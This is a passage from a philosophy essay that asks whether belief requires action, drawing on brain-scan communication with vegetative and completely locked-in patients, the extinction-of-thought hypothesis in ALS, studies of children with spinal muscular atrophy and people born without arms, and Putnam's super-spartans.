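Martin Monti and colleagues then turned the test into a way of answering questions, in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010). The procedure had five steps:

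1. The patient hears "tennis" and imagines hitting a ball back and forth for 30 seconds, then rests for 30 seconds, and repeats this several times. The scan records what his brain does when he imagines tennis.
2. He does the same for walking round his home or a familiar city.
3. The researchers give him a code, such as tennis for yes and walking for no.
4. They ask a question to which they can later check the answer, such as whether his father's name is Alexander. He hears only the word "answer", imagines one activity or the other, rests, and repeats this several times.
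5. The researchers compare this scan with the first two. If it looks more like the tennis scan, they record a yes, and if it looks more like the walking scan, a no.

This worked without error in 16 healthy people. Of 54 patients diagnosed as vegetative or minimally conscious, five could produce the patterns on request. The researchers asked one of them, a man doctors had considered vegetative for years, six yes-or-no questions. He answered five correctly, and on the sixth his brain showed almost no activity in either set of regions. Someone guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. At the bedside, nobody could get him to answer yes or no in any way.

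The second method also deals better with Greenberg's objection. The man heard the same word, "answer", whether the right reply was yes or no, so that word cannot explain why he imagined tennis after one question and walking after another. The most natural explanation is that he understood the question, remembered his father's name and used the code. Because tennis has nothing to do with his father, he had to combine a belief about the name, a belief about the code and a desire to reply. Functionalists identify beliefs by this kind of practical reasoning, which in his case ended in a mental action.

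The largest of these studies, Yelena Bodien and colleagues' *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), combined data from 353 patients at six centres who were tested with brain scans, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, or both. Of the 241 patients who did not follow instructions at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them in these tests. The patients were not a random sample, so the figure may not hold for unresponsive patients in general.

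Of another 112 patients in the study who could follow instructions at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed the brain tests. The tests therefore miss many people who understand the instructions. A patient may fall asleep, tire quickly or be unable to keep up the imagery for long enough. The trouble with hands suggests that damage to the pons may impair imagined movement, so a conscious patient might fail the tennis test because she is bad at imagining tennis.

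### Other ways to answer

Patients have also answered through bodily responses that nobody controls directly but that people can change by what they think about. Gosseries and colleagues describe a code in which patients imagine a lemon for yes, which makes their saliva less acidic, or milk for no, which makes it more acidic. In a study reported in Discover's *Paralyzed Patients Communicate Via Their Pupils*, patients answered by doing mental arithmetic, because mental effort widens the pupils.

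Kaufmann and colleagues attached vibrating devices at two places on the Italian woman's arm, one that vibrated often and one that vibrated rarely, and asked her to attend to the rare vibration. The brain produces a distinctive electrical wave about a third of a second after an event the person is waiting for. A brain–computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity into a signal such as a letter or a yes, used this wave to identify her target correctly four times out of four. A version with four vibrating devices, meant for spelling, performed better than chance but was less practical than the eye code she already had.

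In each of these methods, the patient deliberately performs a mental task, and an instrument detects a physical effect of it. Brain responses that need no effort are much weaker evidence. For example, a person's own name can produce a different electrical response from other names, but Gosseries and colleagues note that this also happens in people who are asleep and in vegetative patients who never recover. The different response shows that the brain has distinguished one sound from another, which might happen without any belief.

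### Are there fewer inert thinkers than there seemed?

To confirm that a motionless person has beliefs, someone has to find another output. This may be a later report, such as a volunteer's description of her paralysis after the drug wears off, or a response through a channel that nobody had tried. The beliefs may exist before anyone finds the output. Tavalaro remembered lonely nights in the institution before anyone knew that she was conscious. She was not an inert thinker, because she already had some control over her eyes and face, and her family discovered that she could respond this way. Some patients diagnosed with impaired consciousness may be in a similar position. In *Assessment of Language Functions in Patients With Disorders of Consciousness* (Kujawa, Zurek and colleagues, 2021), six such patients used an eye-controlled device and completed about 70% of the language tasks on average.

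The man who answered questions about his father is a different case. If he had no control over any muscle, he was an inert thinker both before and during the scan, because changes in blood flow are not motor output. The scan showed that at least one real person has been an inert thinker, or very close to it.

The man knew his father's name before he entered the scanner, just as a temporarily paralyzed volunteer keeps her beliefs while she cannot move. So even if brain activity counts as output whenever a machine can read it, he already had the belief while he was still inert. A defender of dispositions can say that he was ready to answer all along and lacked only a suitable channel. This seems right, but it makes the requirement easy to meet, since almost any conscious person who can direct her thoughts could answer through some possible machine.

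*What names for covert awareness?*, a review of the terms for such patients, describes a related disagreement among doctors. In 2009 Joseph Giacino and colleagues suggested that some of these patients might have a "functional" locked-in syndrome, with thought partly preserved but no way to express it. Steven Laureys and Nicholas Schiff later wanted to reserve the name for patients who communicate reliably through brain signals. On their usage, a conscious patient's diagnosis can depend on whether anyone has found a way for her to answer. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, which has to rest on evidence, but being able to answer would be a poor definition of having thoughts.

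All these tests depend on mental action, which limits what they can show about belief. Anyone who passes can direct her thoughts, so her case can count against the view that belief requires a readiness to *move*, unless her injury merely masks that readiness. But her case is compatible with the more liberal view that belief requires a readiness to act in some way, if only in thought. A counterexample to that view would be someone who takes things to be true but cannot deliberately imagine, attend or calculate. These tests could not distinguish her from a patient with no thoughts at all, because both would fail every one.

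## The completely locked-in state and the claim that thinking fades

Some people lose even the eye movements that locked-in patients use to spell. This happens mainly in the late stages of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. When the breathing muscles fail, patients need a ventilator to survive, and those who accept one may live long enough for their eye muscles to fail too. They are then in the completely locked-in state, with no voluntary movement left.

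In *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, Kübler and Birbaumer (2008) suggested that completely locked-in patients may lose the capacity for goal-directed thinking because nothing they intend ever happens. If they are right, the completely locked-in state is the one real case in which losing the ability to act also ends this kind of thinking.

### Stimulus, response and effect

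A rat that gets food for pressing a lever will eventually stop pressing it if the food stops coming. Psychologists call this extinction. Ruf, De Massari and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Classical Conditioning and Brain-Computer Interface Control*, explain how it might apply to thought. A patient intends to lift her arm, but it doesn't move. The same happens with all her other intentions, and over a long period she stops forming them.

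This idea rests on ideomotor theory, which Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, trace back to Aristotle and, in the nineteenth century, to William James and Carl Lange. On their account of the theory, thoughts are originally consequences of movements. A person moves, perceives the movement and what it brings about, and so becomes able to think of it. The woman with the umbrella might have learned to use it in four steps:

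1. Rain falls on her (the stimulus).
2. She opens the umbrella, expecting to stay dry (the response).
3. The rain stops hitting her, or the umbrella blows inside out (the effect).
4. If the effect is not the one she expected, she changes her plan for next time.

In complete paralysis, she never reaches the third step. According to the hypothesis, she then gradually loses the planning and the ideas that guided it.

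Some support came from experiments on rats paralysed with curare and kept alive artificially. Ruf and colleagues report that these rats could not learn to control their internal organs to get a reward or avoid a shock. They could still learn by classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to one event because another regularly follows it. After researchers paired a tone with something unpleasant, the rats' heart rate and blood pressure changed when the tone sounded. But the rats' failure to learn a new way of controlling their organs does not show that they had stopped having goals.

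In *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, Birbaumer (2024) compares the extinction of thought to the "learned non-use" that Edward Taub studied in monkeys. Taub cut the nerves that carried sensation from one arm, and the monkeys stopped using that arm although they could still move it. He then tied down the good arm for several weeks, and after many failed attempts the monkeys began to feed themselves with the affected arm again. If the comparison is good, it suggests that repeated failure can suppress an ability without destroying it.

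The hypothesis also leaves out the effects of mental actions, which paralysis does not prevent. A paralysed woman may try to remember the name of a song and succeed, or set out to plan her son's birthday and arrive at a plan. In both cases, her effort achieves her goal. Mental actions like these might be enough to keep her pursuing goals, unless for some reason only effects in the outside world count.

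### Devices that stopped working

The hypothesis was mainly a response to disappointing results with brain–computer interfaces. According to *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG*, Birbaumer and colleagues developed the first speller for locked-in patients with ALS in the late 1990s. Patients learned to select letters on a screen by controlling a slow change of voltage in the cortex.

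Kübler and Birbaumer combined the results of 35 people who had trained with such devices, 29 of whom had ALS. Seven were completely locked in, and none of the seven regained the ability to answer yes or no. Across the whole group, people with more severe paralysis did worse, but this relationship disappeared when they left out the seven. Performance therefore dropped when people lost their last movement, rather than gradually as paralysis worsened. This fits the hypothesis, since a patient with one working muscle can still make things happen.

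It is also consistent with less dramatic explanations, because people at this stage often have other problems. *Transition from the locked in to the completely locked in state* (2011) describes a patient with ALS who lost all muscle activity while researchers were following the case. The patient could no longer use visual or tactile signals either, so a device with a screen was useless. Electrical responses in the brain still indicated that cognition had survived. Patients who cannot blink may lose clear vision as their corneas dry out, and ALS sometimes damages the frontal and temporal lobes.

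In *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* (2024), Séguin, Maby and colleagues, an unconnected French team, played the word "yes" repeatedly in one ear and "no" in the other. To answer, a person attended to one ear and counted the words that lasted slightly longer than the rest, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response. This worked for 17 of 18 healthy people. The team also tested seven severely disabled patients, all clearly conscious and able to communicate with their eyes or head. Two scored 100%, and the other five did no better than chance. Since conscious people can fail such a task, a completely locked-in person's failure is poor evidence that she has stopped thinking.

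Birbaumer, Silvoni and two colleagues nevertheless went further than the 2008 paper in *Ideomotor silence* (2012). They called their paper speculative, but wrote that intentional thinking does disappear in patients with ALS after long and complete paralysis.

### A refutation that the journal withdrew

Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues then seemed to disprove the hypothesis in *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (2017). They asked four patients questions such as "Your husband's name is Joachim?" and used infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. Neuroscience News' *Brain Computer Interface Allows Completely Locked In People to Communicate* reported that seven out of ten responses were correct. Birbaumer, the senior author, said in Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Paralyzed patients communicate first time* that the results "overturn my own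 theory".

Critics found flaws in the paper's methods, as Séguin and colleagues recount, and the journal retracted it. The retraction removes the paper as evidence against the hypothesis but doesn't support the hypothesis. In 2024 Birbaumer still wrote that four completely locked-in patients had learned to answer yes and no with infrared measurements, the same number of patients and the same method as in the retracted study.

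He also describes a German woman, W.F., who lost her last eye movements in 2010 and began working with his group two years later. Electrical recordings failed, but he reports that infrared measurements then gave reliable answers for years. If so, she is a very strong counterexample, because she had spent two years unable to affect anything around her. But her answers depend on the same disputed technique, so the argument has to rest mostly on other patients.

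### Attending to a light

Okahara, Takano and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis*, followed three people with ALS for 27 months. One of them, a 37-year-old woman, could at first answer questions with slight eye movements. About six weeks into the study she lost all movement, and two doctors independently diagnosed her as completely locked in.

Her device used a flickering light. The visual cortex responds to a steady flicker with electrical waves of the same frequency, which become stronger when the person pays attention to the light. The researchers taped the woman's eyes open, placed the light to one side and told her to attend to it or ignore it. The computer counted her as attending if the waves stayed above a threshold for four seconds, and as ignoring the light if they stayed below it for 30 seconds. She averaged 78.9% correct, where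 guessing would give 50%. Electrodes near her eyes picked up no movement that matched the task.

Her family also used the device to ask her questions. Single answers were not always reliable, so they sometimes repeated a question. They asked her nine similar questions about whether she would like to give her father a gift box of beer for Father's Day, and her answers were all consistent. Choosing a present required a goal and probably some beliefs about her father, so these answers are better evidence of thinking than attending to a light on request.

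Her control was uneven, and in 13 of her 40 sessions she scored within the range that guessing could produce. She had also begun training while she could still move. Afterwards she had between one and four sessions in most months, and the researchers told her each time how she was doing, so her efforts never went long without effect. A defender of the extinction hypothesis could argue that this training kept her thinking from fading. If so, a few short sessions a month are enough to prevent extinction, and the danger is much smaller than the hypothesis suggested.

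### Steering a tone

*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct test, because it describes a man who learned to control his device after losing his last usable movement. He was born in 1985 and developed ALS in his late twenties. He communicated first with an eye tracker, then with a letter board that his family used while watching his eyes, and finally with electrodes that detected eye movements too small to see. By the end of February 2019, this last method had also failed. In March, surgeons implanted two 64-electrode grids in areas of his cortex that prepare and control movement.

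For nearly three months, the researchers asked him to use his old strategy of moving his eyes, and to attempt or imagine moving his hands, tongue and feet, but they found no consistent response in his neurons. Birbaumer recalls wondering whether his own prediction had come true.

On day 86 the researchers changed the task. A computer turned the firing rate of one or a few channels into a tone that rose as the neurons fired faster. It updated the tone four times a second, so the man could hear at once whether what he was doing worked. He shifted the tone on his first attempt. On day 98 he matched a target tone, and from day 106 he used high tones for yes and low tones for no to choose letters as a synthesised voice read them out.

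Before each spelling session he practised matching tones, and over the following year he succeeded in 4,936 of 5,700 trials (86.6%). A computer scored these trials, so the figure does not depend on anyone's interpretation. His spelling was less consistent. He tried to spell on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them, at about one character a minute. Three of the authors judged what was intelligible, accepting misspelled words if the family or an experimenter could agree on the meaning. They may have been generous in some cases, but that can hardly explain a message like "no shirts but socks". He also spelled his own name and those of his wife and son correctly when the researchers asked him to copy them.

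His messages express beliefs as well as goals. He asked for goulash soup and invited his young son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood*. He wanted everybody to put gel on his eyes more often, so he evidently had a belief about how often they did it. He wrote some suggestions in English for improving the speller, because he knew two of the researchers were not native German speakers.

His paralysis may have left him a trace of motor control. When the researchers reanalysed the recordings from around his eyes, they found slight differences between yes and no even after he could no longer use the eye-movement system. These differences showed up only over tens of trials, which made them useless for communication. Doctors have no agreed clinical definition of the completely locked-in state, and in practice they usually go by whether the patient has any means of communicating.

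### The test and the reformulation

According to Silvoni and colleagues, a single patient could disprove the extinction hypothesis by learning to communicate through a brain–computer interface after becoming completely paralysed, provided he had never controlled the same system before. They argue that the implanted man learned a new skill. He had never tried to match tones by changing how fast his neurons fired, and his usual strategy of imagining eye movements had produced only chance results. They cannot rule out that he steered the tone by imagining eye movements, but even then he would have had to learn how those imagined movements affected it.

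By this test, his case seems to refute the hypothesis. Silvoni and colleagues propose revising it instead, because several things may have protected him. He had been completely paralysed for only about four months when he first succeeded. He already knew the speller, including which colour stood for which group of letters. He also had a lifetime's experience of forming intentions and seeing the results, and they think a person can use such experience to learn new connections even without moving. His brain scan had shown no significant abnormality, and they assume that his family and the researchers supported him well. In their revised version, the length of the paralysis and the lack of reward may not be the only causes of extinction, and a patient's social circumstances matter too.

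His knowledge of the speller seems the least important of these reasons. It saved him from learning a new arrangement of letters, but it could not have given him the intention to write to anyone. The short interval is a better reason, and his later success does not weaken it. Once he could spell, people answered him and brought him things, so the following year did not test what happens to someone whose intentions have no effect.

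However, the first version of the hypothesis did not say how long extinction takes, as Silvoni and colleagues acknowledge. Unless its defenders name a period, they can always say that a patient who succeeds had not been paralysed for long enough. The man who answered questions by imagining tennis may be better evidence, because doctors had considered him vegetative for years. But his condition came from a brain injury, and he may have had some movement that nobody had noticed.

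Birbaumer co-wrote the paper that proposed the hypothesis and the studies by Okahara, Chaudhary and Silvoni. He deserves credit for publishing evidence against his own idea, but the evidence would be stronger if a team without him had repeated it. His current view is also unclear. In a 2024 article he writes that the extinction of thinking "does not take place", but later in the article he assumes that it partly does, over several years without communication. His reason is that patients who had been completely paralysed for years, and who could answer yes or no, never learned to spell out words. But the one patient who did learn had electrodes inside his cortex, which give a much clearer signal, so the equipment may explain the difference.

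The users of implants reported in 2026 were not completely locked in, so their results do not settle the matter. Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026) reported in June that a severely paralysed person had used an implant independently at home to speak and operate a computer. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, published by The Next Web, identifies the user as Casey Harrell, who had spoken through it for more than 3,800 hours and returned to full-time work. Silvoni and colleagues had already set aside an earlier success with a speech implant because the user could still move his eyes and neck. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* mentions another person with late-stage ALS who used an implant at home for about seven years. This is good evidence that control can last, but it does not show that a person can acquire control after years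 of total paralysis. The man implanted in 2019 still appears to be the best case of that kind, and he had waited only four months.

### Needing action and consisting in action

If people do stop thinking about goals after years in which nothing they intend has any effect, as the hypothesis says, this would show that thinking depends causally on action, but not that action is part of what thinking is. Muscles likewise waste away without exercise, but exercise is not part of a muscle.

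Gradual decay would even count against the strictest constitutive claim, that a person believes something only while she has the power to act on it. On that view, a patient's beliefs should disappear on the day her last eye muscle fails. If her thinking instead takes months or years to fade, she can think without acting during that time.

A philosopher who says that belief consists in a readiness to act could make better use of the hypothesis. The paralysing drug only masked the woman's readiness to take her umbrella, whereas extinction would change more than her muscles. If she had stopped forming intentions altogether, then even after a cure she might hear the rain and walk to the door without taking the umbrella, or not get up at all. Her readiness would be gone, at least until she learned to pursue goals again, and the philosopher would have to conclude that her belief had gone too. Anyone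 who thought she still believed it was raining would have a real counterexample to the philosopher's view, which the paralysed volunteers could not provide.

Birbaumer makes both causal and constitutive claims, and it is not always clear which he has in mind. His account of extinction is causal: it says that thinking fades when rewards stop. But he also considers *defining* a thought as a concept or perception based on movement. On this definition, he writes, someone completely paralysed from birth could never have the thought of a house, even if people regularly carried her in and out of one. This conclusion follows from the definition, so no observation of a patient could confirm it. He also claims that people first learn to think from the effects of their movements. Evidence could bear on this claim, but studies of patients with ALS can't test it, because these patients had all acted for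 decades before they fell ill.

### Would beliefs fade along with goals?

The hypothesis is about intentions and planning, and people can stop planning and still have desires. After years of complete paralysis, the woman might never plan to go out but still prefer the nurse to shut the window when it rains. She would then have both a belief and a desire, so her case would pose no special difficulty for philosophers who define the two together.

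The case is harder if she has lost her desires as well. Stalnaker defines belief partly by what a person is ready to do to satisfy her desires. If she wanted nothing, this half of his account could no longer distinguish a belief in rain from a belief in sunshine. Her brain might still register the rain, but only as a tree's rings register its age. Functionalists can also identify a belief by its effects on other mental states. She might still conclude that the street was wet and be surprised to learn that it was dry. And if she began to want things again, as Taub's monkeys began to use their neglected arms, her belief about the rain could start to guide her without her having to learn about the weather again.

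Ruf and colleagues took the extinction hypothesis seriously and designed a method of communication that depends on something close to belief surviving. Paralysed rats could still learn by classical conditioning, so the researchers hoped to communicate with patients in a way that required no learned control. They played healthy students true and false sentences that differed only in the last word, following the true ones with one noise and the false ones with another. They hoped the brain would develop a different response to each kind of sentence, which a computer could then read as yes or no. The students still had to think "yes" or "no", and the computer told the two apart only 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The method could help a completely locked-in patient only if she still registered which sentences were true, so it assumed that a patient who had lost her goals would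 keep much of her knowledge.

The idea that a person could lose all her beliefs in this way also seems odd. Somebody who gives up because nothing she tries has any effect seems to have learned that trying is useless, and that looks like a belief. A behaviourist could answer that a rat stops pressing a lever without believing anything about the lever, and that a patient might stop forming intentions just as automatically. If that can happen, it had not happened to the man with the implant. After months in which all his attempts to communicate had failed, he still tried something new when the researchers asked him to.

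## People who could barely move from birth

People whose muscles have been weak since infancy provide a better test than patients with ALS of whether a person must act to *acquire* beliefs. Researchers have learned most from children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), an inherited disease that kills the nerve cells running from the spinal cord to the muscles. Because SMA mainly affects the spinal cord, a child can be almost unable to move yet not have the widespread brain damage that causes many other childhood movement disorders.

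Doctors classify spinal muscular atrophy by when it starts and what the child learns to do. In type 2, symptoms appear between about 6 and 18 months, and the child can sit but never walks unaided. In type 1, they appear in the first six months, and without treatment the child never sits unaided.

### Toddlers who had never crawled

*Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes three experiments with toddlers with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) who had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. In the first, Rivière and Lécuyer hid a small object under one of several cups on a tray, then turned the tray half a circle before the child could search. The 12 children with SMA, aged 21 to 36 months, did as well as healthy children of the same age.

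The second experiment, reported in *The C-not-B error*, was harder. Rivière and Lécuyer moved a toy between three hiding places without letting the child see it move. The 14 children with SMA, whose average age was 29 months, searched correctly. The 14 healthy children tended to search the last hiding place, but they did much better when the researchers changed the time between hiding and searching. This supports what Rivière and Lécuyer had suspected, that the healthy children were answering on impulse. If the researchers are right, the children with SMA did better because they held back a wrong answer, not because they understood more about hidden objects. The healthy children's first reach was then a poor guide to what they could work out about the toy.

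The third experiment tested how well 12 children with SMA, aged 24 to 37 months, understood and used French words for spatial relations. They understood these words as well as healthy children did and used them better, especially "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find difficult.

Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest two explanations. One is that children who cannot explore watch more carefully. In the second experiment, the children with SMA took longer than the others to start reaching on the first trial but not on the next, so weak muscles alone cannot explain the delay. The other is that a child who cannot fetch a toy has to tell an adult where it is. On this account, the child has learned about space partly by acting, though she acts by speaking and an adult does the fetching.

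The groups were small, and the children were already about two and a half. Healthy babies solve simpler hiding tasks at around 12 months. A child with SMA might have reached that stage late and caught up before anyone tested her.

### Answering with the eyes

Children with type 1 SMA can move much less. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, studied 22 of them, aged 3 to 11, who were not receiving any of the new drugs for the disease. In an intelligence test, the children chose which of six pieces completed a pattern. The examiner pointed to each piece in turn, and the children signalled yes or no with their eyes, eyebrows or a sound. Their median IQ was 120, and nobody scored below 100. In another test, the children heard a sentence and chose which of four pictures matched it. The 13 who completed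 it had a median score at the 50th percentile for their age.

The children who moved least had about the same IQs as the rest. The two oldest, aged 10 and 11, scored 3 and 4 on a motor scale that runs from 0 to 64, and neither could speak, but each had an IQ of 110. Across the whole group, children with better motor scores spoke more clearly, but motor scores had almost no relation to IQ.

The study had no control group, and it included only children who could already signal yes and no. A child who understood nothing would not have qualified, so the study cannot show how common good understanding is in type 1 SMA. Research on this is also sparse. In *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, Polido, Miranda and colleagues (2019) searched thirty years of research and found only nine studies that met their criteria. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically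 diverse developmental conditions*, a review of research using vocabulary checklists, mentions an Italian study in which 81% of babies with type 1 SMA had normal comprehension at eight months.

More recent results are less encouraging. Institut de Myologie's *Cognitive problems are common in children with SMA* describes 20 German children with type 1 SMA who received one of the new drugs early. Of these children, 55% had cognitive problems. Shapiro's *Around half of treated SMA type 1 children show cognitive dysfunction* reports that such problems were more likely in boys and in children who needed help with breathing or feeding.

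Lack of movement is one possible cause, but it would not easily explain why boys did worse. Zappa and colleagues left out children with epilepsy, low blood oxygen or respiratory failure, so their group may have been healthier. The German doctors also used broader tests. Zappa and colleagues warn that many standard tests require a child to handle objects or speak, which can make a severely weak child seem less able than she is.

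### Children with severe cerebral palsy

Cerebral palsy is a disorder of movement and posture caused by an injury to the developing brain. *Psychometric properties of the English language version of the C-BiLLT* reports that about 16% of children with it can hardly move. An estimated 15 to 30% of those with extensive motor impairments cannot speak at all, according to *Implementing the language comprehension test C-BiLLT*.

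Ordinary language tests for young children use toys. The tester might say "put teddy in the box", and a child who cannot use her hands can look at the teddy and then at the box. But as *The UK C‐BiLLT* points out, the tester then has to guess whether she means in the box, on it or under it. The C-BiLLT avoids this problem by asking the child to choose the picture that matches a spoken word or sentence, by looking at it if necessary.

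Children with cerebral palsy vary greatly in how much they understand. The review of vocabulary checklists describes a group of patients aged 2 to 18, 36% of whom understood no communication of any kind. It also describes children who could not speak but came to understand more and more words, though most did so more slowly than usual.

The failures are weak evidence about whether belief requires action, because the injury that stops a child moving may also damage the parts of her brain she needs for language. The successes are better evidence, because a child who has never spoken or handled a toy but looks at the right picture when she hears "the ball is under the table" has learned what "under" means without ever putting one thing under another.

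### Understanding hands without having any

Some psychologists hold that people understand an action they see by covertly imitating it, a process called motor simulation. People born without arms cannot simulate hand movements, since they have never made any. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments on how well people born with absent or severely shortened arms perceive, predict, understand and remember hand and arm actions. Despite some variation between individuals, they did as well as other people.

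People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it really is, unless that position would be awkward for a real arm. The people without normal arms had the same illusion, with the same exception, so they must have learned from watching other people what arms can comfortably do. Before this finding, researchers had taken the illusion as a sign that the observer was simulating the movement with her own body.

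Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, later tested a group of eight, five of whom had taken part in their earlier research. When an actress mimed actions such as playing the guitar, they needed to see no more of the video than other people did to recognise what she was doing. The researchers then showed them films in which only 12 moving dots, marking an actor's main joints, were visible. Of 20 arm actions, the seven people with legs typically recognised 10, compared with 14 for the control group. They had no such trouble with leg actions. The eighth person, who was born without legs as well as arms, did worse than the controls on both. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in an ordinary film, the group recognised nearly all of them.

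Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded that people could recognise even the dots efficiently without simulation, but they withdrew that conclusion and now think simulation helps when an action is hard to make out. They consider it possible, but less likely, that people without arms compensated by developing unusually good visual recognition. Either way, a person can know what someone else is doing without ever having been able to do it herself.

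### Kittens and crawling babies

The best-known evidence that movement matters comes from kittens. In a study published in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked and pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The researchers then placed each kitten between an apparent drop and a shallow side. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but those that had ridden did not seem to distinguish between the two sides.

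In a later experiment, Hein and colleagues let kittens see through one eye while they walked and through the other while a machine carried them. The kittens passed the test with the first eye and failed it with the second. They may not have learned to see depth with the second eye, or they may have seen it but been unable to use it to guide their legs. Only the first explanation would mean that the kittens did not think there was a drop.

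Other researchers had difficulty repeating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues let some carried kittens watch toy cars race round a track, and these kittens could tell the drop from the shallow side. Kittens that had seen as much light but had nothing interesting to watch could not. The carried kittens in the original experiment may therefore have lacked a reason to pay attention. This fits the suggestion that toddlers with SMA make up for not moving by watching more closely.

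The psychologist Joseph Campos and his colleagues have studied what changes when babies begin to crawl. If an adult hides a toy in one place several times and then hides it somewhere else while the baby watches, babies of eight or nine months often search the old place. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reports a comparison of babies all eight and a half months old. After a three-second wait, 76% of those who had spent at least nine weeks crawling or moving about in a baby walker searched the right place, compared with 13% of those who could not yet get around. Seven babies with spina bifida, a spinal defect that delays crawling, found a hidden toy on 14% of trials before they could crawl and 64% afterwards.

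Babies who crawl early may be more mature in other ways, and the babies with spina bifida were also getting older. Anderson and colleagues accept that nobody had yet shown that crawling *causes* better searching. They had stronger evidence about fear of heights. They let babies who could not crawl practise steering a small powered vehicle. Later, they lowered these babies, and others who had not had the practice, towards a drop and towards a shallow side. The babies who had practised showed a greater increase in heart rate over the drop, compared with the shallow side, than the others did.

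Crawling seems to help with some kinds of search more than others. When researchers carried babies round to the other side of a table, those who could crawl on hands and knees found a hidden object far more often than those who could not crawl, but the two groups did equally well when the researchers turned the table instead. Rivière and Lécuyer turned the tray in their first experiment, so the result may be weak evidence about the skill that crawling improves. Their other experiments are better evidence that children can do without crawling.

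Children may also benefit more from choosing where to go than from using their legs. In an experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, children aged four to six explored a large room and later had to find objects in it. The children who did best had either walked freely or sat in a wheelchair and told an adult where to push it. Those whom an adult had led or pushed without letting them choose where to go did worse.

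Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving around by oneself is neither necessary nor sufficient for developing spatial skills. Anderson and colleagues also accept that a child could acquire these skills in another way, but they think movement is the usual way and makes the necessary experiences almost inevitable.

### How much they had moved

All of these people, and the kittens, had moved at some point in their lives. Some of the details below are inferences from the usual course of the condition, because nobody recorded how much each participant had moved before birth.

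| Group | Movement they had | Movement they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers with type 2 SMA | Probably normal movement before birth and in the first months; then looking, speaking, reaching and, in most cases, sitting | Crawling, walking, driving a powered wheelchair |
| Children with type 1 SMA | Probably normal movement before birth in most cases; then eye movements, sounds or unclear speech, and weak limb movements; 15 of the 22 used powered wheelchairs | Sitting unaided, walking |
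| Children with severe cerebral palsy | Some movement before birth; then usually eye movements and poorly controlled movements of the face and limbs | Often speaking, pointing and handling objects |
| Adults born without normal arms | Looking, speaking and, in all but one, normal or nearly normal use of the legs; some had part of an arm, and one had working hands at her shoulders | Most ordinary arm actions; in one person, leg actions too |
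| Carried kittens | Walking in the dark; looking around in the light | Walking while they could see |

The adults had especially extensive experience of physical action. Technology Networks' *How people born without hands reveal brain flexibility* reports that people born without hands often use their feet for everyday tasks, including those that involve tools.

Movement before birth may matter even though it is not deliberate. Anderson and colleagues note that experimentally restraining an embryo causes abnormalities in its nervous system as well as its muscles and skeleton. In type 0 SMA, the rarest and most severe form, a baby moves little even in the womb. According to *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, these babies need help to breathe from birth and do not live beyond six months. They have moved less than anyone else, but they die too young for anyone to find out what they believe.

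Still, the evidence refutes some versions of the acquisition claim. A child does not have to walk around things to learn where they are, or perform an action to know what it is. A girl with type 1 SMA who has never held an umbrella could believe that it is raining and that the umbrella is behind the door. If asked whether her mother should take the umbrella, she could answer with her eyes.

The evidence does not refute Birbaumer's claim that people first learn to think from the effects of their movements. The girl has looked at a cup and had someone hand it to her, so she has formed intentions and seen the results, even though other people did most of the work. Hein later proposed that eye movements provide an inborn link between vision and other movement, and she has had eye movements too. But if a few small movements are enough, the claim is much weaker. The girl can use the same glance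 to ask for a cup, to agree that it is raining and to pick out a picture of a violin. The differences between these thoughts must come largely from what she has seen and heard.

Nobody has tested a person who has never controlled any muscle. Almost all the tests in this section require a voluntary response, which she could not give. Her heart rate could be measured near a drop, but it could rise in reaction to the drop without her believing anything about it. A brain scan might detect her thoughts, but the usual instruction to imagine playing tennis might mean nothing to someone who had never moved. She would also have had to learn language without ever being able to answer anyone. Even she would have inherited a brain shaped by ancestors who acted, so if she had a belief, it would refute only the claim that believers must have acted themselves.

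## Putnam's super-spartans and Strawson's weather watchers

Every human being, even one who has hardly moved, descends from creatures that moved a great deal, so philosophers have to invent thinkers who lack even that connection to action. The best known are the weather watchers, which Galen Strawson described in *Mental Reality* (1994). They are a more radical example than Hilary Putnam's super-spartans, who could show that they are in pain but never do.

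### Pain that nobody shows

Putnam invented the super-spartans in *Brains and Behavior* (1963) to refute logical behaviourism. The adults of this imaginary community have learned to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince, grit their teeth or sweat, although they feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone else. They occasionally say that they are in agony, but in a pleasant, even voice.

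A behaviourist could point out that such a remark is behaviour, and that the children, who have not yet learned self-control, still cry. Putnam therefore supposed that after a few million years the children are born sharing their parents' values and never cry. He also imagined super-super-spartans, who do not even admit to being in pain. One of them may think that another minute of the pain will make him scream, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but he tells nobody.

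The argument is short:

1. If logical behaviourism is true, then "he is in pain" implies something about how he behaves, or at least about how he would normally or probably behave.
2. A super-super-spartan can be in pain although nothing of the kind follows.
3. So logical behaviourism is false.

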